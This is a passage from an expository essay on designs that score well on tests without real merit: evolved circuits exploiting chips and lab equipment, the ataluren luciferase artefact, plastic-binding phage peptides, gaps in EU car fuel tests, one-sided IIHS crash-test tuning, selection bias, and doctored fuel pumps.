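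Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter (2021), in *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware*, first checked how much these newer chips differ from each other. They hand-designed a simple oscillator, a chain of logic blocks in which each triggers the next, and loaded it onto four chips of the same model at the same room temperature.

| Chip | Frequency | Difference from chip 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.503 MHz | none |
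| 2 | 9.912 MHz | +409 kHz |
| 3 | 9.538 MHz | +35 kHz |
| 4 | 9.365 MHz | −138 kHz |

The fastest of the four chips ran almost 6% faster than the slowest. A clocked design with a normal safety margin would work on all of them, but a circuit that relies on exact delays might not.

The researchers then evolved an oscillator that was supposed to produce a set number of pulses per second, using a population of 50 over 100 generations. A microcontroller counted how often the output rose past 2 volts in one second, and the score was $1/|f-n|$, where $f$ is the target and $n$ the count. The score depended only on the number of pulses, not their spacing. The best circuit reached the top score with an output that stayed high except for dips at irregular intervals. In later measurements, its frequency was off by as much as 100 Hz in either direction.

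This circuit did much worse than Thompson's on three other chips of the same model. Two of them gave no measurable output. The third oscillated at about 30 kHz, a completely different frequency from the original chip's. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude until the output dropped to zero. The output recovered once the chip had cooled. After refrigeration at 7 °C, the circuit took several minutes to start working.

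The popular story about Thompson's circuit therefore fits this oscillator better. But the oscillator is only one circuit, tested on three other chips, so it doesn't show how often evolved circuits fail completely when moved to another chip. Thompson's search was also fifty times as long, and its score required a steady output. Either difference may have made his circuit more robust.

*Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) replicated the tone experiment on an iCE40. The search again produced a circuit that distinguished the tones, so Thompson's result did not depend on the Xilinx model he used. The new setup could load more than 130 times as many designs per second as earlier approaches.

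## Can a design draw its success from the test equipment?

Thompson's tone circuit depended on the chip it ran on, and other designs have depended on equipment that nobody thought of as part of them. In an experiment at the University of Sussex, some evolved circuits apparently scored well by amplifying radio signals from nearby computers. Researchers who screen molecules have a similar problem. A compound can act on the enzyme that produces the reading, and a peptide can stick to the plastic dish instead of its target.

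### Ten transistors and no capacitor

Paul Layzell, Thompson's co-author on the analysis of the tone circuit, built his own board for evolving circuits. In *The ‘Evolvable Motherboard’* (1998), he complained that researchers could not choose an FPGA's basic components and that test equipment could reach only a small part of the chip. His board is a triangular grid of about 1,500 electronic switches, according to *Towards Epistemically Autonomous Robots* (Bird, Layzell and colleagues, 2003). Components plug into the grid, and a computer connects them by opening and closing the switches, which takes less than a millisecond.

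*The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes an experiment in which Layzell tried to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output swings back and forth at a steady rate. Engineers usually set the rate with a capacitor that discharges through a resistor. Low frequencies need large capacitors, which are hard to fit on a chip, so Layzell used an evolutionary search to look for a design without any. He gave the search ten transistors to connect and a target frequency of 25 kHz.

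Transistors oscillate only when the voltages across them are just right, which almost never happens in a random circuit. Layzell's first trials, which rewarded only the frequency and amplitude of oscillation, confirmed how rare this is. He therefore also rewarded the amplitude of any output, even noise, to get the search started.

An instrument converted the output's frequency into a voltage, and a computer read it 20 times at intervals of 100 microseconds. The fitness function was

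$$F = \begin{cases} a + k\,\dfrac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\,\bigl(f_{\text{target}} - |f_{\text{target}} - f|\bigr) & \text{if } f > 60\ \text{Hz} \\[2mm] a & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $a$ is the average amplitude, $f$ the average frequency, and $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ the lowest and highest of the 20 frequency readings. The bracket is largest when the average is exactly on target, and the ratio in front of it is 1 when all the readings agree. The 60 Hz limit keeps the circuit from earning frequency points with hum from the British mains, which is at 50 Hz. Layzell chose $k$ so that 25 kHz corresponded to 3 volts, which made a perfectly steady signal on target worth 3 points on top of the amplitude. The frequency instrument responded to any signal above 10 millivolts.

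Ten of the 20 runs produced real oscillators, within 1% of the target and with an amplitude of at least 100 millivolts. Even these depended on their particular parts. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%, and a simulation that included the expected stray capacitances didn't oscillate. Bird and Layzell think the switches almost certainly contributed to the oscillation, since each has a little resistance, capacitance and inductance.

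### The radio

Some other circuits also scored highly, but on an oscilloscope they showed only 10 to 50 millivolts, at a rapidly fluctuating frequency. Bird and Layzell concluded that these circuits were amplifying radio signals from computers in the laboratory.

The scoring made this possible in two ways. It rewarded amplitude, which favoured amplifiers regardless of what they amplified, and an amplifier that picks up a signal near the target frequency can also score points for frequency. The 20 readings covered only about 2 milliseconds, and the signal was stable enough over that time to pass as steady.

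A radio needs an aerial, and its input must draw almost no current from the weak signal. The copper tracks on Layzell's board served as the aerial, and they led to an open switch with a resistance of at least 100 megohms. As a result, when someone brought a hand close to one of the non-oscillating circuits, its output voltage often rose, and it fell again if the person was earthed.

The hand effect is good evidence that the circuits could pick up electric fields. It doesn't show that the computers were the source, and Bird and Layzell write only that it "seems" some circuits had amplified radio signals. Switching the computers off and watching the output would be a decisive check, but one of them was running the experiment.

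By the definitions used for the heater, the circuit exploited the test setup. The computers supplied the oscillation that the circuit was supposed to generate, so away from computers it would presumably have nothing to amplify.

Bird and Layzell were pleased with the radio. They were interested in how new senses evolve, and they knew of only one earlier device that had developed its own sensor in a comparable way. In 1958 the British cyberneticist Gordon Pask grew iron threads between electrodes in a dish of ferrous sulphate, giving the system more current when it behaved as he wanted. In about half a day he trained it to distinguish a 50 Hz tone from a 100 Hz one. Someone who wants a sensor would count both devices as successes, but Layzell's fitness function was meant to produce an oscillator.

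They also argue that a simulation could not have produced the radio, because its programmer would first have had to include radio waves. Designs can exploit simulators too, as the soft robots did when they gained energy from coarse time steps. But a simulated design can exploit only what is in the program, while a physical one can also exploit things in the laboratory that no one has listed.

### An oscilloscope, a soldering iron and the order of switches

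In earlier experiments, Layzell had evolved circuits that stopped working when he unplugged the oscilloscope he was using to observe them. An oscilloscope's input has a very high resistance, in this case 10 megohms, so engineers usually assume it has no effect on the circuit. These circuits used it as a path to ground. When Layzell simulated one of them with a resistor in place of the oscilloscope, it worked, which confirms this explanation. It also suggests that adding an inexpensive resistor would repair the circuit.

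Some of the evolved oscillators worked until someone unplugged a soldering iron on a nearby workbench. They apparently did not need the iron, because when Layzell loaded the circuit onto the board again, it oscillated whether the iron was on or off. Unplugging the iron had probably sent a tiny disturbance through the power supply, despite its good quality and extensive filtering, and the circuit could not recover.

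The circuit did depend on how it was loaded. If the computer set the same switches in a different order, the circuit failed to oscillate, although the final wiring was identical. Bird and Layzell think the original order left some starting condition, such as an electric charge, that the circuit needed. Every test used the same loading procedure, so the search did not select for circuits that could start in any other way. A product that used this circuit would need the same procedure every time it was switched on, and again after every disturbance in the mains supply.

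### How cells report a result by glowing

Chemists looking for a drug often test hundreds of thousands of compounds, so they need a reading that a machine can take quickly. Many use luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. They put its gene into cells so that the cells make more of the enzyme if a compound has the desired effect. After some hours, they add the enzyme's fuel and measure the light. Luciferase is called a reporter because it has no role in the disease and only shows what the cells are doing.

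PTC Therapeutics used this method to look for drugs against nonsense mutations, which put a stop signal in the middle of a gene, so that cells make a shortened protein that usually doesn't work. The National Human Genome Research Institute's *New Findings Raise Questions About Process Used to Identify Experimental Drug* (2009) reports that nonsense mutations account for about 10% of cystic fibrosis cases and 15% of cases of Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle disease. The company put a premature stop signal into the luciferase gene. If a compound helped cells read through the signal, they would make complete luciferase and glow.

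The review *Therapeutic suppression of premature termination codons* reports that about 800,000 compounds were screened. The screening produced PTC124, later named ataluren, which the company's researchers and their colleagues presented in *PTC124 targets genetic disorders caused by nonsense mutations* (2007).

### Brighter light without more read-through

The amount of luciferase in a cell depends on how fast the cell makes it and how long it lasts. If a cell makes the enzyme at a constant rate $s$ and half of it breaks down in a time $t_{1/2}$, the amount settles at

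$$E = \frac{s\,t_{1/2}}{\ln 2}.$$

A compound can raise $s$ by helping cells read through the stop signal, or raise $t_{1/2}$ by protecting luciferase from breaking down. If the cells already make a little complete enzyme, either change makes them glow more brightly, and researchers cannot tell from the light alone which one occurred.

Auld, Thorne and colleagues argued in *Mechanism of PTC124 activity in cell-based luciferase assays of nonsense codon suppression* (2009) that PTC124 was probably discovered because of the second effect. They had tested 70,000 samples at the US National Institutes of Health for interference with firefly luciferase. Of the compounds that inhibited the enzyme, 71 had the same chemical core as PTC124.

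A luciferase inhibitor can make cells brighter. Luciferase with an inhibitor attached can be harder for the cell to break down, so it accumulates. When the researchers later add a large excess of fuel, the fuel displaces the inhibitor, and all the accumulated enzyme lights up.

Auld and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways:

- They measured PTC124, ten close relatives and two unrelated luciferase inhibitors. The more strongly a compound inhibited the purified enzyme, the lower the dose that made the cells glow ($r^2 = 0.85$).
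- They exposed purified luciferase to trypsin, an enzyme that digests proteins. PTC124 extended its half-life from 8 to 17 minutes.
- They repeated the cell test with a different luciferase, from a soft coral called the sea pansy. Two antibiotics known to cause read-through, G418 and gentamicin, raised the signal with both enzymes. PTC124 raised it only with the firefly one.
- They found a compound that inhibits only the sea pansy enzyme, and it raised the signal in the sea pansy test.

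The last two results are the most persuasive, because real read-through should not depend on which luciferase the cells make.

Stabilisation could also explain nearly all of the increase in signal, but it would have to be almost complete. After 72 hours with PTC124, the firefly signal was about 14 times that of untreated cells. Auld and colleagues give the enzyme's normal half-life in cells as about 4 hours. By the formula above, if cells kept making the enzyme for 72 hours and none of it broke down, they would accumulate about 12 times the usual amount.

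The same group worked out the chemistry in *Molecular basis for the high-affinity binding and stabilization of firefly luciferase* (2010). Luciferase joins PTC124 to part of ATP, the molecule cells use to carry energy, and the product inhibits the enzyme by binding it extremely tightly. Standard detection reagents contain large amounts of coenzyme A, which relieves this inhibition. The bright reading therefore required two parts of the test setup, the reporter enzyme and the detection reagent.

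PTC Therapeutics' researchers found that PTC124 did not change the amount of messenger RNA, the working copy of the gene, so the cells were not simply using the luciferase gene more. But they did not check whether the enzyme was lasting longer. Gentamicin had no effect in their test, which in hindsight looks like a warning, though Auld and colleagues suggest a harmless explanation. Laboratories often maintain such cell lines with related antibiotics, which can make the cells less responsive to gentamicin.

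Chemists then made thousands of variants of the compound and judged them by the same firefly luciferase reading. PTC124 inhibited luciferase over 20 times as strongly as the best related compounds in the NIH collection, which no one had tried to improve. If Auld and colleagues are right, much of the chemists' effort went into making a better luciferase inhibitor. *High-Throughput Screening to Predict Chemical-Assay Interference* (2020) uses ataluren (PTC124) as its reference luciferase inhibitor.

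Wilkinson, Reynolds and colleagues reported that SMT C1100, another candidate drug for Duchenne, also inhibits firefly luciferase. They describe luciferase tests as "plagued" by artefacts in both directions.

### Does ataluren work anyway?

A drug can work even if its discoverers misread the test that led them to it. Auld and colleagues said that PTC124 might cause read-through as well as stabilise luciferase, and the institute noted in its 2009 release that the company had evidence from tests without luciferase. In cell and animal models, PTC124 had increased the proteins that are missing in cystic fibrosis and Duchenne muscular dystrophy.

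Supporters of the drug have since added to this evidence. Roy, Friesen and colleagues, a group of company and university researchers, reported in *Ataluren stimulates ribosomal selection of near-cognate tRNAs to promote nonsense suppression* (2016) that the drug makes cells insert an amino acid where the premature stop signal would otherwise end the protein. *Ataluren suppresses a premature termination codon in an MPS I-H mouse* (2022) points out that the drug has restored many proteins unlike luciferase. It also cites a report that discounted the luciferase explanation under the conditions of the original screen.

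Other laboratories found no such effect. McElroy, Nomura and colleagues (2013), in *A Lack of Premature Termination Codon Read-Through Efficacy of PTC124 (Ataluren)*, tried many reporters and saw no read-through. *Aminoglycosides, but not PTC124 (Ataluren), rescue nonsense mutations in the leptin receptor* (2017) compared PTC124 with G418 on a mutated receptor for the hormone leptin. G418 restored signalling to about 20% of normal, and PTC124 restored none at any dose.

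The laboratory dispute is hard to settle from outside because both sides used positive controls and several kinds of test. The evidence for the artefact in the firefly test is much stronger than the evidence that ataluren never causes read-through.

Regulators instead had to decide whether the drug benefits patients. Late-stage trials in cystic fibrosis showed no significant improvement in lung function. The European Union conditionally authorised the drug, sold as Translarna, for Duchenne and asked the company for more evidence. The European Medicines Agency first recommended against renewal in 2023 and maintained that position through several reviews, according to Duchenne UK's *European Commission decides not to renew the market authorisation of Translarna*. The Commission ended the authorisation on 28 March 2025. EMA's *Translarna* attributes the decision to a lack of confirmed effectiveness.

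PTC Therapeutics (2026) announced on 12 February that it had withdrawn its US application for Translarna. The Food and Drug Administration had told the company that its data were unlikely to provide substantial evidence of effectiveness. The drug is still on sale in some countries. In its October results, PTC Therapeutics (2026) reported $48.5 million in third-quarter revenue from the drug, including an order from the Russian government.

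These decisions are weak evidence about the firefly test. Drugs from valid screens often fail in patients too, and an approval would not have made the original reading any more reliable.

### Peptides that stick to the dish

Researchers use phage display to find peptides (short chains of amino acids) that bind a chosen target, such as a protein. Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. Researchers prepare a huge mixture of them, each with a different random peptide on its surface and the gene for that peptide inside. They coat a plastic dish with the target, pour in the mixture and wash away the phages that don't stick. They then collect the phages that remain, multiply them in bacteria and repeat the process. After a few rounds, the strongest binders should dominate.

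Washing removes phages that stick to nothing but leaves those that stick to the dish, and some peptides bind polystyrene very well. Researchers usually cover the bare plastic with a harmless protein first, but plastic binders can get past some of these coatings. Different laboratories have isolated the same plastic-binding peptide while looking for binders to unrelated targets.

An ordinary follow-up test can appear to confirm the result. Researchers often check their phages with an ELISA, in which a colour change shows that something has bound to the bottom of a small well. These wells are also polystyrene, so a phage that binds to plastic gives the same signal with or without the target, as the supplier New England Biolabs explains in *When performing an experiment using Ph.D.™ Phage Display*. Someone who measures only the wells with the target may mistake a strong signal for independent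 confirmation.

The plastic binder resembles Layzell's radio because in both cases a search kept whatever raised the reading, and some part of the equipment could raise it. Bird and Layzell write that unconstrained evolution may exploit "any physical characteristic that can influence circuit behaviour". The same problem can arise in a chemical screen without evolution, because the library already contains compounds that interfere.

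### Why the equipment is often the easier route

How often a search finds such a design depends partly on how common these designs are compared with genuine solutions. In Layzell's experiment, a real oscillator needed precise voltages across several transistors, while almost any amplifier earned some points. About one in a thousand samples in the NIH collection was a luciferase inhibitor of PTC124's family. At that rate, a library of 800,000 compounds would contain about 800.

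If the library also contained ten compounds that really cause read-through, and all 810 made the cells equally bright, nearly 99% of the bright compounds would be artefacts. Repeating the test wouldn't help, just as it didn't with the bench-warmed heater. Raising the threshold would help only if real read-through gave a brighter signal than stabilisation.

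## What if a product is tuned to the test without any trick?

The narrow heater performed badly in most homes, even though it had no test detector and the laboratory did nothing to help it pass. Thermal windows in diesel cars are a close parallel. Much better statistics exist for two other cases, the official fuel consumption of European cars and an American crash test that struck only the driver's side for five years.

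### A gap that kept growing

European laboratories measure a car's carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions on the dynamometer. Nearly all the carbon in the fuel leaves the engine as CO2, so the test also measures fuel consumption. In 2009 the EU set binding targets for the average official CO2 emissions of each manufacturer's new cars, with penalties for missing them. Official emissions had been falling by about 1% a year, and then began falling by about 3% a year.

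Tietge, Díaz and colleagues (2019), in *From Laboratory to Road*, compared the official figures with the fuel that cars actually used. They combined drivers' online fuel logs, company fuel cards, a household survey and magazine road tests, which together covered about 1.3 million cars in eight countries. They define the gap as

$$\text{gap} = \frac{\text{real-world CO}_2 - \text{official CO}_2}{\text{official CO}_2}.$$

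The gap between official and real CO2 emissions grew from about 8% for 2001 cars to 39% for 2017 cars, by which time it cost an average driver about €400 a year in unexpected fuel. Over that period, official emissions fell by 30%, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre, while real emissions fell by only about 10%.

Drivers who log their fuel online may not be typical, but that would mainly affect the size of the gap. It could explain the gap's growth only if the difference between these drivers and others changed over time. The German logs also agree with a survey designed to represent the whole population.

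The gap's growth is more informative than its size, because a test that is merely easier than real driving should produce a fairly steady gap. The rules of this test, the NEDC, had last changed in the 1990s, so the growth had to come from changes in the cars, in how manufacturers tested them, or in how people drove. Tietge and colleagues report that driving behaviour, biofuels and the arithmetic effect of dividing by a smaller official number don't account for it. They also found that the gap tended to jump when a manufacturer redesigned a model, which is when engineers have the most freedom to suit it to the test.

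### Where the fuel savings came from

Some of the gap comes from equipment. Nearly every new car now has air conditioning and an entertainment system, but laboratories switch them off for the test. Stop/start systems, which cut the engine when the car stands still, save more fuel in the official test than on the road.

The larger part comes from freedom in the test procedure. Before a dynamometer test, someone has to measure how strongly air and tyres slow the car, so that the laboratory can set the rollers to match. Independent organisations measured higher resistance than the manufacturers had submitted. One study that Tietge and colleagues cite attributes more than a third of the gap to these "road load" values, and another attributes more than half to tolerances and flexibilities in the laboratory test. A tolerance is a range that the rules allow, such as the NEDC's range of laboratory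 temperatures. An engine that starts warmer has less friction to overcome. A manufacturer that picks the favourable end of every range gets a lower figure without breaking a rule.

Strictly speaking, using rollers with too little resistance exploits the test setup, because part of the measured savings comes from the rollers and would not occur on a road. Only savings from the car itself, such as those from stop/start, are purely overfitting. The official figure includes both kinds of savings, and most seem to come from the setup.

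After 2015 the gap stopped growing. Manufacturers had met their 2015 target two years early, and the next one was not due until 2020, so they had little reason to push the official figures lower. Tietge and colleagues also suggest, without settling on one explanation, that manufacturers may have used up most of the flexibilities in the test, or that the Volkswagen scandal made further test optimisation look risky.

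### What the fuel meters show

The EU began replacing the NEDC in September 2017 with a procedure based on a more realistic driving cycle, the WLTC. Since 2021, new cars have also had to carry a meter that records their lifetime fuel use. Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values?*, analysed the newest available readings, from about 8 million cars.

| Year of registration | Gap, combustion cars and ordinary hybrids | Gap, plug-in hybrids |
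|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

The new procedure narrowed the gap. In German fuel logs, cars registered in 2018 used 30% more fuel than the old official values and about 8% more than the new ones. The gap in the logs was 12% for 2023, which is lower than the meters show, probably because the logs include few company cars.

It is harder to tell whether the gap is growing again, because the rise from 18% to 19% is small and the 2023 readings cover only 13% of the combustion cars and ordinary hybrids registered that year. Díaz and colleagues weighted each model by its sales; without this weighting, the 2023 figure would be nearly 23%. The European Commission's first report on the meters gave higher figures for cars from 2021, 23.7% for petrol and 18.1% for diesel, according to Agence Europe's *CO2 emissions from cars around 20% higher in real-life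 conditions*.

The official emissions figure for a plug-in hybrid is based on the assumption that people drive a certain share of the distance on electricity. The actual share is far smaller, so plug-in hybrids registered in 2023 emit, on average, about five times their official figure.

The gap also differs by make. Over the three years, excluding plug-ins, it averaged 9% for Toyota and 26% for Renault and Fiat. A car with an official figure of 120 g/km and a 9% gap would emit about 131 g/km on the road, while one with an official figure of 110 g/km and a 26% gap would emit about 139 g/km. A buyer who relied on the official figures would therefore choose the car that emits more.

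### Picking the best of a hundred

Selection alone can produce a gap between a design's test score and its true merit. To calculate the size of that gap, suppose a team has 100 candidate designs and keeps the one with the best test score. As before, the score is $M = G + \xi$, where $G$ is a design's true merit and $\xi$ is its error specific to this test. Suppose also that merit and error are independent and that each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

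The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1+1} \approx 1.41$. The highest of 100 random draws from a bell curve is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score should be about $2.51 \times 1.41 \approx 3.5$. Merit and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that on average, and the winner's expected merit is about 1.8. A team that could measure merit directly would have found a design with a merit of 2.5 on average.

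More generally, if the error has standard deviation $\sigma$ and $c_n$ is the expected highest of $n$ draws from a standard bell curve, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{winning score}] = c_n\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{winner's merit}] = \frac{c_n}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}}.$$

With a less faithful test ($\sigma = 2$) and 100 candidates, the winning score rises to about 5.6, but the winner's merit falls to about 1.1.

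| Candidates | Score, $\sigma = 1$ | Merit, $\sigma = 1$ | Score, $\sigma = 2$ | Merit, $\sigma = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.4 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 8.6 | 1.7 |

More candidates widen the gap because merit makes up a fixed share of the winning score, $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, which is a half when $\sigma = 1$ and a fifth when $\sigma = 2$. A longer search raises the score, but the same share of the increase is merit and the rest is error. With $\sigma = 2$, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 adds 3.0 points of score and 0.6 of merit.

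If the team chooses a design before testing it, the expected error in its score is zero. If the team uses the score to choose the design, that same score is too optimistic on average. Testing more candidates still improves the product here, though slowly. It may not when the errors have heavy tails.

In the German fuel logs, the gaps became larger and more spread out. Part of the spread comes from differences between drivers. If the cars' own gaps also diverged, the change resembles a move from $\sigma = 1$ towards $\sigma = 2$, and the official figure became a poorer guide for choosing a car.

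If the team then puts its winner through a different test that measures the same merit with an independent error, the expected score drops from 3.5 to 1.8, even though nobody has cheated. A crash-test laboratory ran a similar experiment in 2016.

### Seven SUVs, hit on the other side

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it added a "small overlap" test, in which a car hits a rigid barrier at 40 mph (64 km/h) with only 25% of its width. This imitates hitting a tree or the corner of another car. The impact bypasses most of the car's front structure, so the cabin has to withstand much of the force. About 10% of the first cars tested earned a good rating and 40% a poor one, according to IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* (2023).

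Manufacturers responded quickly. Mueller, Brethwaite and colleagues (2014) found in *Structural design strategies for improved small overlap crashworthiness performance* that some had reinforced the cabin or added energy-absorbing parts in the wings, while others had fitted structures that push the car sideways, off the barrier. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed 97 models, and nearly three-quarters of those models then earned a good rating.

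In IIHS's small overlap test, the barrier always struck the driver's side, because every car has a driver and many have no passenger. For *Small overlap gap* (2016), IIHS engineers crashed the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good ratings.

| Vehicle | Passenger-side rating | Compared with the driver's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Slightly weaker structure |
| 2015 Buick Encore | Acceptable | Almost identical structure, but the driver dummy's head slid between two airbags |
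| 2015 Honda CR-V | Acceptable | Slightly more intrusion |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Acceptable | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Marginal | 10 inches (25 cm) more intrusion; the door hinge pillar tore off |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Marginal | Substantially more intrusion |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Poor | 13 inches (33 cm) more intrusion; the door opened |

Intrusion is how far the crash pushes the car's structure into the cabin. Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, name it as the main reason the passenger's ratings differed from the driver's.

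Only the RAV4 and the Rogue looked different on the driver and passenger sides after engineers removed the bumper covers. IIHS thinks the manufacturers of the Forester and the CX-5 probably used stronger or slightly thicker material on the driver's side, which isn't visible from outside.

Part of the pattern has innocent explanations. All seven vehicles had been picked for their good ratings, so some decline on a second test is expected, as with the hundred designs. The steering wheel and pedals also need supports that happen to brace the driver's footwell. IIHS accepts that the small differences in the Tucson and the CR-V could be normal variation between tests, but a difference of 33 cm is far too large to be explained that way.

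The best evidence that the choice of side mattered comes from a check with the older "moderate overlap" test, in which the car hits the barrier with 40% of its width. The RAV4 and the CR-V did about as well on the passenger's side as on the driver's. Many models are sold worldwide, and countries that drive on the left run this test on what Americans call the passenger's side, so manufacturers had a reason to protect both sides. They had no such reason with the small overlap test, because only IIHS ran it.

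Toyota did not deny it. *IIHS Finds Front Passenger Gets Less Crash Protection, May Add New Test* (Meier, 2016) quotes a statement in which the company said it had improved the driver's side at once instead of waiting to re-engineer both sides. It was already building improvements to both sides into its newer models, starting with the 2016 Prius. David Zuby of IIHS said the institute had encouraged manufacturers to fix the driver's side first if that let them improve more cars sooner.

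### After the passenger ratings began

IIHS started rating the passenger's side in 2017 and made a good or acceptable result a condition of its top award for 2018. IIHS's *Ten out of 13 midsize cars earn good ratings* (2017) reports that, of the first 13 midsize cars, ten rated good, one acceptable and two marginal. None rated marginal or poor for structure, and the main weakness was airbags that let the passenger's head slip past.

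These were newer cars of another class, so they can't be compared directly with the seven SUVs. But manufacturers had known since June 2016 that the rating might come. Becky Mueller, who led the research, said some had clearly taken notice. She said many of the cars had passenger airbags apparently designed for this test and for one the government was considering.

In a later round of tests, five of seven small SUVs earned good ratings, according to Safe Home Alabama's *Good Ratings for Five Small SUVs in Passenger-Side Small Overlap Crash Test*. Pickups did worse, with five of 11 models rated marginal and the Toyota Tundra rated poor (Automotive World's *Most pickups need better passenger side protection*). By March 2023, nearly every vehicle IIHS tested earned a good rating on both sides.

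### The case for building to a test

One can defend all this tuning. Manufacturers use a standard to learn what to build for, and a firm that complies has done what the people who wrote it wanted. If the tested condition matters in real life, people benefit even when the firm improves nothing else.

Suppose the tested conditions make up a share $w$ of real use, and a manufacturer improves performance there by $\Delta$ without making anything else worse. The score rises by $\Delta$ and the real quality by $w\Delta$, so the product gets better even though the gap between score and quality grows. Stronger steel on the driver's side is an example, since it protects in crashes that hit that side and presumably doesn't make the passenger less safe.

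Death rates support the defence. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* (Teoh and Monfort, 2023) found that drivers of good-rated cars were 12% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of poor-rated ones, after adjusting for factors such as the driver's age and the car's weight. The figure covers all frontal crashes because crash records don't identify small overlap ones, so the benefit in the crashes the test imitates is probably larger.

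Schumacher, Teoh and Nolan (2026), in *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety’s crashworthiness ratings program*, estimate that 48,352 more people would have died from 1999 to 2024 if the share of good-rated cars had never risen. That total covers all the crash tests they studied. The driver-side small overlap test accounts for about 3,600 of the lives saved and the passenger-side test for 185.

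The institute is judging its own programme, and its estimate for the driver-side test may be too high. The institute assumes that a good rating cuts deaths by 20% among people wearing seat belts and 25% among the rest, compared with all lower ratings together. Teoh and Monfort's adjusted figure is only 12%, even compared with the worst-rated cars. The passenger-side estimate is based on an effect of just 3% for people wearing belts, and there is no other published analysis to check it against. Even so, half the estimated benefit would be worth having.

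The gains from tuning tend to be limited to what the test measures. By 2012, about 90% of rated vehicles had a good rating in the original IIHS side-impact test. When IIHS later made that test more severe, only one of the first 20 small SUVs rated good (IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test*). When it began to rate protection in the back seat, two of 15 small SUVs rated good (IIHS's *New crash test spotlights lagging protection for rear passengers*).

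The defence is much weaker for fuel consumption. Under the old cycle the official figure fell by 51 g/km and the estimated real one by 19 g/km, so a little over a third of the improvement appeared on the road. For combustion and hybrid cars alone, ICCT (2024) puts the official reduction between 2009 and 2022 at 19.5% and the real one at 5.8%. Real emissions might have risen without the targets, though nobody can measure this, so even 5.8% may understate what the rules achieved. But much of the remaining official reduction came from roller settings and tolerances, where $w$ is zero because nobody drives on the rollers outside the test. The flexibilities also penalise firms that don't use them, because a manufacturer that declares realistic values has to spend more to reach the same target, as Tietge and colleagues point out.

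The same targets did produce real savings, nearly all from battery cars, which emit no tailpipe CO2 in the laboratory or on the road. Between 2018 and 2023, average official emissions fell by 28% and real emissions by 15%, according to Díaz and colleagues. Excluding zero-emission cars, the real reduction was 1%.

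## How can detecting, exploiting and overfitting be told apart?

A good test score followed by poor results in use doesn't show what went wrong. In the heater example, the switching, bench-warmed and narrow heaters all scored 90 in the laboratory and averaged 60 in homes. An investigator can usually learn more by repeating the test the design passed, changing one thing at a time.

### Four checks

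1. Change a suspected cue and keep the physical demand the same. A sudden change of behaviour points to detection.
2. Swap or remove parts of the test setup. If performance collapses, the setup was probably supplying some of it.
3. Keep the setup and vary the demand gradually. A smooth decline points to overfitting.
4. Inspect the mechanism for a branch that depends on a cue, or for a hidden dependence on the setup.

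For the switching heater, the investigator can separate the cue from the demand by keeping the room at 20 °C and warming only the thermostat with a small lamp. The checks should then give these results:

| Check | Switching heater (detecting) | Bench-warmed heater (exploiting) | Narrow heater (overfitting) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm only the thermostat, to 21 °C | drops to 60 | stays at 90 | stays at 90 |
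| Insulate the heater from the bench | stays at 90 | drops to 60 | stays at 90 |
| Cool the room slowly to 15 °C, with the bench kept warm | drops to 60 almost at once | stays near 90 | declines gradually to 65 |
| Inspect the mechanism | a rule about 20.0 °C | a path for heat from the bench to the outlet thermometer | a burner and fan sized for 20 °C |

Test detection is easier to find by starting from the complete official test and breaking one condition at a time than by starting from ordinary driving and adding conditions one at a time. If a car runs clean only while ten conditions all hold, the first method will show a change after at most ten attempts. With the second, the investigator sees no change until all ten hold, and there are 1,024 combinations to try. The car also needs a restart between runs, because software like Volkswagen's, once in road mode, stays there for the rest of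 the trip.

Removing part of the setup can also lower the score of a design that only detects the test, because the missing part may have been its cue. Varying the strength of the suspected influence helps distinguish detecting from exploiting. If the bench is half as warm, the bench-warmed heater should lose about half of its extra 30 points. A design that uses the warm bench only as a signal would keep or lose its whole advantage.

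None of these signs is conclusive. A design that doesn't detect the test can still fail abruptly, as a normal digital circuit does near its thermal limit, and a programmer could make a design that does detect the test change its behavior gradually. A drop in performance after a cue is changed is much stronger evidence than no drop, which rules out only the cues that someone thought to change.

### Fuel pumps that were right at five and ten gallons

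In 1995, drivers in and around Los Angeles began complaining that certain petrol stations had cheated them. County inspectors tested the pumps by dispensing five or ten gallons, their usual amounts, into calibrated containers, and the pumps passed. The complaints continued. When investigators pumped random amounts instead, the pumps delivered 7% to 25% less than the display showed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inspectors Make Sure Drivers Get Their Fair Share at the Pumps*. The tolerance at five gallons was about 0.5%.

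Prosecutors accused four men of illegally reprogramming the chips in 140 pumps at 12 stations. The Christian Science Monitor's *Keeping Tabs on Weights and Measures That Don't Add Up* reported in November 1998 that the company, Mepco Oil, and its president had agreed to pay $640,000 in a civil suit without admitting liability. A county official said the pumps were also accurate at one gallon, another amount inspectors routinely tested.

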